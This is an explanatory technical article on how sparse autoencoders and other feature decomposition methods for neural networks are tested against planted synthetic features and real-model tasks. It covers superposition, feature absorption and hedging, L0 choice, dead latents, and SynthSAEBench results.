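# Synthetic ground truth and downstream tasks as tests of feature decomposition methods

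## What a feature decomposition claims and how it could be checked

Feature decomposition methods break the internal activity of an artificial neural network into simpler parts, called features, that people can study one at a time. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activity while activating only a few of its own many units at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million units on the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

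Nobody knows which features GPT-4 really uses, so researchers cannot check a decomposition of it directly. Instead, they either put known features into artificial data and test whether the method finds them, or test whether the features it finds in a real model help with some task. Neuroscientists have long had to use similar checks on brain recordings. How much either check can establish depends on what researchers claim the decomposition shows.

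### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers, and the state of a layer on one input is a list of numbers, the activation vector. It would be convenient if each number, the output of one artificial neuron, stood for one thing. Often it does not: many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore treated features as directions in the space of activation vectors, which need not line up with any neuron. On this view the activation vector $h$ for an input $x$ is a weighted sum,

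$$h(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on that input, for instance how French a text is. The strength may depend on the input in any complicated way. Only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear.

This is the linear representation hypothesis, which SAEs assume. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all of them do. The weak version has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations. The strong version is false for some models. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle, which requires two dimensions. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition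 in Neural Networks*, note that such a circle might also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into one layer.

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features, such as three colours, stored in two dimensions. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. When a single feature is on with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and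 setting the negative ones to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. With two features on at strength $t$, both of their readings drop to $t/2$. With all three on at strength $t$, the vectors cancel, so the activation is the same as for an empty input and no decoder can tell the two apart.

Superposition helps a network only when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are off on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features fired often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

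### The sparse autoencoder

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which rules them out for a layer in superposition. An SAE learns a dictionary of $L$ directions, with $L$ usually much larger than $m$. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

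The encoder turns the activation vector into a code $z$ of $L$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is the strength of one SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, the SAE's candidate for some $w_i$. The vectors $b$ are learned offsets and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that switches most entries off. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} ,$$

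where $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse and the optional term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ brings back latents that have stopped firing.

Two numbers summarise the outcome. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert_2^2} .$$

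The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries of $z$ on one input. For a good dictionary of fixed size, more active latents allow a closer fit, so a fair comparison of SAEs holds L0 equal.

The variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The original L1 SAE uses a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and the sum of the entries of $z$ for $S$. Shrinking the active entries also lowers that sum, so the penalty reduces the activations of latents that should be active. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input, setting the rest to zero. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $nk$ largest entries across $n$ inputs. In one of their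 SAEs, some inputs then used a single latent and others more than 80. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which its output is zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

Two other designs change more than the threshold. A Matryoshka SAE sums the loss over nested portions of the dictionary, so the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. General concepts tend to end up in the early latents. A matching pursuit SAE replaces the encoder matrix with an iterative procedure. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has made $k$ picks.

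### Why a perfect reconstruction is not enough

A dictionary can reach an explained variance of 1 without containing the layer's true features. Suppose a layer holds two features, "French" with direction $a_1 = (1,0)$ and "legal text" with direction $a_2 = (0,1)$, each either off or on with strength 1. An SAE with the dictionary $\{a_1, a_2\}$ reconstructs every activation exactly. An SAE with the dictionary $\{b_1, b_2, -b_2\}$ does too, where $b_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ are the same pair turned by 45 degrees. French alone is then $(b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt2$, and legal text alone is $(b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt2$, which requires the direction $-b_2$ because an SAE's strengths cannot be negative. Any other rotation of the pair also gives exact reconstruction, with opposite directions added where needed.

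Sparsity was supposed to decide between the true dictionary and the turned one. Suppose exactly one of the two features is on with probability $p$ and both are on with probability $q$. The true dictionary then has an L0 of $p + 2q$ and the turned one an L0 of $2p + q$, so the true dictionary is sparser whenever the features occur singly more often than together. With $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.02$, the true dictionary has an L0 of 0.24 and the turned one 0.42.

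But an SAE with one more latent than the true dictionary can score better than the true dictionary. It uses $a_1$ for French text that isn't legal, $a_2$ for legal text that isn't French, and $b_1$ for French legal text. An ordinary ReLU encoder can do this by computing $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, $\text{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$ and $\sqrt2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ for an activation $(h_1, h_2)$. Reconstruction is still perfect and L0 falls to $p + q = 0.22$, but the latent for French no longer fires on French contracts. Feature absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a general one, is closely related.

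The trick relies on both strengths being fixed at 1. If they vary independently, the inputs with both features on scatter over the whole quadrant, and no single diagonal passes through them all. A wider dictionary can still use the trick with many diagonals, one for each ratio of strengths. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, but would have no structure worth studying.

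Classical work on sparse codes gives the conditions under which sparsity does settle the matter. The easier problem is the one where the dictionary $D$ is already known and only the code is missing. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the standard answer to Candès and colleagues (2005): the code is unique if $D$ has the restricted isometry property, which requires that for a suitably small $\delta$

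$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. In words, any small group of dictionary directions must be nearly perpendicular. A simpler condition is low coherence, meaning that no two directions are too similar. The French-legal direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its parents, so a strict enough bound on coherence would exclude it, but the usual SAE loss contains no such bound.

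If the dictionary is unknown too, the features must also appear in enough different combinations in the data. Nelson and colleagues cite Spielman and colleagues (2012) for learned dictionaries and prove a version for SAEs. They assume that any feature can be the only one that two inputs share, that no two features always occur together, and that feature strengths vary. They also require near-isometry, but only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. Two SAEs that meet these conditions and reconstruct well must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, and the difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case of more features than dimensions, again only if no data point contains more than a set number of features.

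SAEs trained on real models probably don't satisfy any of these conditions. Checking the restricted isometry property requires testing every group of $k$ directions in the dictionary, which is infeasible at realistic sizes. Nelson and colleagues instead trained the same TopK SAE several times, from different random starts, on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. After matching, the directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The sets of latents active on a given input agreed much less, with an intersection about 0.40 of their union. Two codes that differ this much cannot both be the one the network uses. Agreement between runs would have been only weak evidence that they had found the network's code, since two runs can learn the same French-legal direction.

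### Three claims and two kinds of test

Korznikov and colleagues attack the premise behind SAEs, which they describe as the idea that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together yields directions that align with the model's true features and correspond to meaningful concepts. This idea contains two claims, and much of the literature adds a third, that the directions are useful.

Recovery is the claim that the learned features are the network's own variables. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) strictly defines full recovery in artificial settings as an SAE code that equals the features' true values, apart from reordering and extra entries that are always zero. Readability is the claim that a person can tell what an SAE latent stands for by looking at the inputs on which it fires. Usefulness is the claim that the features serve a purpose, such as classifying text or changing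 one behavior of the model.

Any of these can hold without the others. The French-legal latent is readable, and a law firm might find it useful, but the network in the example has no such variable. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues refuse to define features as things people understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that nobody has named yet. Recovering the network's variables also doesn't guarantee that they will be useful. Sharkey and colleagues report one SAE latent that tracked grammatical acceptability more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset, but say that more often no small set of latents matches the concept a user wants. One explanation they consider is that the SAE is working as intended and the network doesn't divide the subject into the same concepts as the user.

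To test whether an SAE recovers known features, an experimenter can choose the directions $w_i$, generate vectors by summing them with randomly drawn sparse strengths, and train the SAE on the results. The SAE's dictionary is then compared with the chosen directions, for instance by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average cosine similarity after the best one-to-one matching. Such a planted model usually has no later layers that use the features, so it tests only whether the method finds the directions that generated the data, not whether it finds what a network uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because an architecture that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds if the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other respects, such as how crowded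 the directions are or how rarely the features fire, but nobody knows the right settings for those. Success on planted data tells us less about real models than failure does, because a real network may contain kinds of structure that the experimenter didn't think to plant.

A downstream task on a real model tests whether features are useful. The result is evidence about whether the method recovered the right features only if we also assume that wrong features would have done worse, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Shi and colleagues divide the claims more finely, into six levels. They distinguish between reading a feature's value from the activations, identifying its direction, and showing that changing the feature alters behavior through the claimed mechanism. A good classification score supports the first of these claims and little else on their scale. Interpretability needs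 separate tests, such as whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires.

### The comparison with neuroscience

Spike sorting, which means working out from an electrode's voltage trace which neuron fired when, has the same structure as the problem SAEs address. The electrode picks up several nearby neurons at once, each neuron is silent most of the time, and the experimenter seldom observes any one of them directly. A sorting program has to split the mixture into sparse sources, and a split that accounts for the voltage well can still be wrong. Some of the tools are also the same. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how his group used a form of sparse autoencoder to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into a part for the value of a stimulus and a part for its salience. He then asks whether such components are really the ground truth, as people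 ask about SAE latents.

The comparison with spike sorting fails in one respect: neurons are known to exist as separate cells, while the "true features" of an AI model are a hypothesis. With enough effort, an experimenter can put a second electrode against a neuron and record when it fires. Features don't even have a settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfactory definition among the most important open questions in their field. So when an SAE does badly on a real model, it may have missed the features, or the model may have no single list of features to find. The same doubt applies to the latent states that neuroscientists infer from populations of neurons, since no electrode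 can record a latent state.

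## Small planted models and the failures they exposed

### The first planted models

In the 2022 experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the input was a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, each zero with probability $S$ and otherwise drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the list into $m < n$ numbers and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

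Column $i$ of $W$ is the network's direction for feature $i$, and $I_i$ is that feature's importance. The experimenters fixed the features, their sparsity and their importance, and the network learned the directions in training. It stored more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition, only when it included the final ReLU.

The experiments showed that superposition can happen in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still analyses their model, in a version where every feature is equally important.

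One of the 2022 experiments showed that the features a network represents can differ from the ones the experimenter planted. The network had two dimensions for six features, which came in three pairs whose members always fired together. When each pair fired on fewer than about 5% of inputs, each of the six features had its own direction. When the pairs fired on 25% to 50% of inputs, each pair of features $a$ and $b$ collapsed onto the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. A decomposition method that returned $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ for that layer would describe the network correctly but be marked wrong against the experimenter's list.

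Later in 2022 Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the company Conjecture, planted the directions too. For *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) they drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, switched on about five of them for each data point, gave each active one a strength between 0 and 1, and added them up. They then trained an L1 SAE on the sums and scored it by the mean max cosine similarity,

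$$\text{MMCS} = \frac1G \sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, w_g),$$

where $w_g$ is one of the $G = 512$ planted directions and $d_j$ is a learned one. Unlike the MCC, this score allows one SAE latent to be the match for several features, and it ignores surplus latents.

The SAE recovered nearly all the planted directions, which slightly surprised the team. It did so for L1 penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3, and dictionaries up to eight times too large still worked. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE recovered the features badly even though it reconstructed the data well. Conjecture's *Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) replicated the result, as did Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Researchers took this to mean that sparse coding didn't need complicated methods, and in 2023 two groups applied SAEs to language models.

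In the same post, two dictionaries of different sizes trained on planted data were most similar when the smaller one had the right size, since dictionaries that miss the true features can do so in many different ways. But on a language model with 31 million parameters, the similarity never rose above about 0.4. Sharkey later suspected that he had not trained those SAEs for long enough. The Conjecture team also listed ways in which the planted data might have been too easy, including too little superposition and too little attention to correlations between features. A reader pointed out, and the team agreed, that the recipe correlated only the features' probabilities of firing. Once those probabilities were set, the presence of one feature carried no information about another, so the data may have had hardly any correlation. Most of the failures that researchers found next depend on features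 that do occur together.

### Feature absorption

Let $a$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $b$ the direction of a child feature, such as the word "short". The child never occurs without the parent. The vectors $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1.

An SAE with the true dictionary codes the input $a + b$ with two latents, each at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the child's latent instead points along $c = (a+b)/\sqrt2$, that latent alone reconstructs the input perfectly at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of 1.41. If the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, the average L1 penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and L0 from 0.30 to 0.25, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss. The parent's latent must then stay off whenever the child is present, which is possible if its encoder direction lies along $a - b$, as in the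 French example. As a result, a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S misses "short".

This depends on the hierarchy. If the child sometimes occurred alone, the dictionary $\{a, c\}$ could not represent it, because $b = \sqrt2\,c - a$ requires a negative strength for $a$.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and proved that an SAE can develop it gradually. They let the child's decoder direction contain a share $\delta$ of the parent, as $b + \delta a$, while the parent's encoder direction is $a - \delta b$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the L1 penalty on $a + b$ is $2 - \delta$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty. Part of that reduction comes from letting the child's direction grow longer than 1, which allows smaller strengths. But if all directions must have length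 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still keeps falling as $\delta$ increases, from 2 to 1.41.

The experiment used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all of strength 1, and an SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only together with the common one, the latents for those two features showed absorption and the other two stayed correct. Interference cannot be the cause, because four features fit in 50 dimensions without superposition.

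Absorption also persisted when the most artificial assumptions were relaxed. When the parent feature's strength varied somewhat, its latent no longer switched off completely, but it fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when both features were on at full strength. When the child occurred alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent still dropped to 0.67 when the child was present. In a model with 12 features, absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. This type of SAE allows a fixed number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them for something else.

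All this can have little effect on an average recovery score. The dictionary $\{a, c\}$ has an MCC of 0.85 against $\{a, b\}$, but if it is part of a dictionary of 512 directions and the other 510 are right, the MCC is 0.999.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as the parent feature, because they could check its true value. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 was a fairly good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but another latent, 1085, fired on variants of that word. Latent 1085's direction had about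 a fifth of latent 6510's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

Switching off latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". Switching it off had no significant effect when the probe's direction was removed from the latent first. This is good evidence that the word's latent carried the first-letter information in the reconstruction in place of the letter's latent, and that the language model used that information.

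They then counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs and found some in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more. The count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text. The count covers only spelling, where every word falls under its first letter, so it doesn't measure how much absorption there is among other features, such as those for deception.

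### Feature hedging

Absorption can occur only if the SAE has a latent for the child feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when it doesn't. Their simplest SAE had one latent for two perpendicular features.

Take the same parent and child as before, with the parent alone on 20% of inputs and both on 5%. The natural choice for a lone latent is $a$, which gets the parent right and always misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.050. Now tilt the latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the child. The error on $a$ rises from 0 to $\sin^2\theta$, while the error on $a + b$ falls from 1 to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. Leaving out the SAE's offsets and its sparsity penalty, the average is

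$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest where $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac12$, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The error there is 0.038, and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on these frequencies learned a ratio of about a quarter.

The reconstruction term of the loss causes this, because squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones. A latent that is slightly wrong about two features can therefore have a lower loss than one that is exactly right about a single feature. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help with this pair. The child never fires without the parent, so the tilted latent is active no more often than the correct one.

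Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy between features. When the second feature fired on 20% of the inputs where the first fired and 10% of those where it didn't, the SAE's single latent still mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty, but a penalty a hundred times stronger removed the mixture. When the second feature was more likely to fire without the first, the latent took on a negative component of the second, and no penalty fixed that. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first feature correctly and the SAE's offset absorbed the average of the second. SAEs with two latents correctly learned both features when they were correlated but not hierarchical, so the errors in these cases came from having too few latents.

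Widening an SAE's dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more, because their first few latents amount to a very narrow SAE. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, which suggested that the two errors could be made to offset each other. In a model with one parent and three child features, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner part of the loss a weight of 0.25, and the errors roughly cancelled. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with a similar reweighting beat both the ordinary and the matryoshka SAE on several downstream scores, although one score that should have agreed with the others did not.

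The evidence for hedging in language models is indirect. If a latent has some of a missing feature mixed into it, giving that feature its own latent should draw that component out. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged and the original version. They then measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B, this "hedging degree" was much higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger sizes, and it never reached zero. They also found hedging in Llama-3.2-1B.

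In one case, a single added latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, which fits the theory well. As a general measure, though, the hedging degree has a weak control. Activations vary more along learned latents than along most random directions, so old latents that shifted for an unrelated reason might also move more along the new latents than along random directions. The trend with width is more convincing than the failure to reach zero.

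### The wrong L0

Planted data suggests that L0 has a correct setting, although researchers often treat it as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction. The French and legal features from the earlier example are each on alone for 10% of inputs and both on for 2%, so the true L0 is 0.24. The SAE has two latents and no offsets.

Suppose first that it may use only one latent per input, which is too few for French legal text. With the true dictionary the average squared error is 0.020. If both latents tilt by an angle $\theta$ towards each other, the error becomes

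$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.02\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The minimum is at about 6 degrees, where the error is 0.018. Both directions are now slightly wrong, even though there are enough latents for every feature. The tilt grows with the share of inputs on which the two features occur together.

Suppose instead that the SAE may use two latents on every input. If the latents tilt away from each other by any angle under 45 degrees, French alone and legal text alone can each be written as a sum of both latents with positive strengths. Every such dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, so training does not favour the true one. With an average limit of exactly 0.24 latents per input, only the true dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly.

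*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when L0 is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features because doing so improves reconstruction, and that when L0 is too high, it learns other mixtures. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Conjecture found an early form of this failure at both extremes in 2022, when its recovery of features failed outside a certain range of L1 penalties. It also found that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties.

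In a real model the true L0 is unknown, so researchers infer the right setting from how well the latents perform. In the first-letter experiments of *A is for Absorption*, the letter latents of SAEs with a low L0 gave few false alarms but missed many words. At a high L0, they missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best value differed between letters, and for rare ones such as Z it was the lowest tested. These results support the claim that L0 affects which features an SAE learns, but they don't show that each layer has a single right value.

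### What a small model can establish

The absorption experiment refuted the belief that an SAE will find the true features whenever they are linear and sparse. One counterexample with four features is enough to do so. Because the model had so few parts, the researchers could change one thing, the firing rule of a single feature, and see the failure appear. The experiment does not measure how often absorption happens in Gemma. That depends on how many of Gemma's features form hierarchies, how strict those hierarchies are, and how much the features' strengths vary, all of which the experimenter chooses in a small model.

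This freedom invites the objection that researchers build such models to suit the point they are making. A researcher who suspects that SAEs handle hierarchies badly will plant a hierarchy, and can try another version if SAEs handle the first one well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built several of these small models themselves, have since called the usual ones too small, unstandardised and unrealistic for meaningful comparisons of SAE designs.

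An experimenter can even be mistaken about which features the data contains. The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that SAEs learned combinations of the planted features instead of the features themselves. A commenter showed mathematically that the fault lay in the data. In one dataset the points filled a square evenly, and the commenter argued that its principal directions were the diagonals, not the sides that the experimenter had labelled as features. The experimenter conceded that the first dataset's true features differed from the ones the post had intended and described, which means that the post had judged the SAE against the wrong features.

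The best reply to the objection is that a mechanism found in a small model makes predictions about other systems, and those predictions can fail. Work on dead latents, the ones that never fire on any input, is a good example. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know why the same SAE design had almost none on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They split the input to a latent with encoder direction $w$ into a constant part and a varying part,

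$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. If the constant part is negative and large enough, no input can switch the latent on. From this they derived the share of latents that would be dead for this reason before training even starts. It depends on the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$ of the mean's size to the size of the variation around it:

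$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 when one checks 100,000 inputs. Artificial activations with a chosen $\gamma$ followed the curve closely. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead in this way, and 0.89 with the share that died because they never made it into the top $k$. Subtracting the mean from the activations, to remove the supposed cause, reduced the share of latents dead at the start in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

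None of the three failures above has been tested this strictly, mainly because they are harder to observe than dead latents, which anyone can count in any SAE. Researchers can detect absorption only where they have outside labels for the parent feature, as they do for spelling. The signs of hedging and of a wrong L0 in real models can have other explanations.

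## Large planted dictionaries

In February 2026, two groups tested SAEs on planted models with thousands of features instead of four or twelve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench, a standard artificial dataset for comparing SAE designs, and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered its features best. Korznikov and colleagues planted a simpler but more crowded dictionary. In one version, a plain TopK SAE recovered almost every feature and a Matryoshka SAE recovered almost none. Both groups concluded that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them, which is easier to defend than their conclusions about language models.

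### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction starts as a random unit vector, and 100 steps of gradient descent then push the directions apart by reducing the squared cosines between them. They can't all become perpendicular, because there are about 21 times as many directions as dimensions. The absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

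To generate an activation vector, the program first decides which features fire. Each feature $i$ has a base rate $p_i$, from 40% for the most frequent to 0.05% for the rarest. The rates follow a Zipfian distribution, as word frequencies do, so a few features are common and most are rare. The program draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature and switches the feature on when

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

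where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a rate of 2.5%, for instance, fires when its number exceeds 1.96. If the numbers of two features are correlated, the features fire together more often than chance, but each keeps its own rate. A full table of correlations would have 268 million entries, so the program builds the correlations from 25 shared random factors. They are weak. At the standard settings, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in one direction or the other.

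Feature trees add much stronger dependence. The 128 trees each have one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent fires, and only one of a parent's four children can fire at a time. These rules would make the lower features too rare, so the program draws them more often. If a child should fire on 2% of samples and its parent fires on 10%, the program draws the child at 20%, plus a correction for draws lost to its siblings.

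Each firing feature then gets a strength drawn from a normal distribution, whose mean ranges from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest. The program multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average, so an active "golden retriever" feature tends to be stronger when "dog" is stronger. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector. On average, about 34 features are active. The average length of an activation is 28, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M.

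Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as the planted features, because they expect any SAE for a language model to be narrower than the model's true dictionary. About 25 of the 34 features active on an average sample are among the 4,096 most frequent. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so they could repeat every run with five random seeds.

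### MCC and F1

The mean correlation coefficient compares directions. For $L$ latents with directions $d_j$ and $N$ planted features with directions $w_i$, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(d_j, w_i)| ,$$

where $M$ is the one-to-one matching that makes the sum largest. Suppose that the planted features are "French" at $(1, 0)$ and "legal text" at $(0, 1)$, and that an SAE has learned the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. Both latents are closest to French, but only one of them may have it. Giving French to the first latent and legal text to the second yields cosines of 1.0 and 0.6. The opposite pairing yields 0 and 0.8. The first pairing has the higher sum, so the MCC is 0.8.

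The F1 score measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Each latent is treated as a detector for the planted feature closest to it. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings on which the feature is really present, its recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which it fires, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} .$$

Suppose 12 of 100 texts are French and two of those 12 are contracts. A latent that fires only on the other ten French texts has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91. SynthSAEBench reports the average over all latents.

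F1 allows several latents to be matched to the same feature. In the example with two latents, both would count as detectors of French and could score well, although neither detects legal text. The benchmark therefore also reports uniqueness, which is the number of different features that the latents are closest to, divided by the number of latents. It is 0.5 in the example. None of these scores penalises an SAE with 4,096 latents for the 12,288 features it has no room for.

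### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give these averages for SAEs with an L0 of 25:

| SAE design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

A researcher who chose by explained variance would pick the matching pursuit SAE, whose latents are the worst detectors in the table. The Matryoshka SAE has the best F1 and MCC but the second-worst reconstruction, ahead of only the L1 SAE.

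Setting an SAE's L0 to the true value did not always give the best detectors. When L0 was set to 20 instead, the F1 of the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs rose to 0.82, while that of the Matryoshka SAE fell slightly to 0.86. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gain to absorption, which reduces the number of active latents that an SAE needs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes to detect the 4,096 most frequent features, and these had an average F1 of 0.974. A linear detector can therefore find nearly every firing of these features from the activations, so interference between features can't explain an F1 of 0.73 or 0.88. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained with labels and each used the threshold that maximised its F1, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing whenever its output is above zero.

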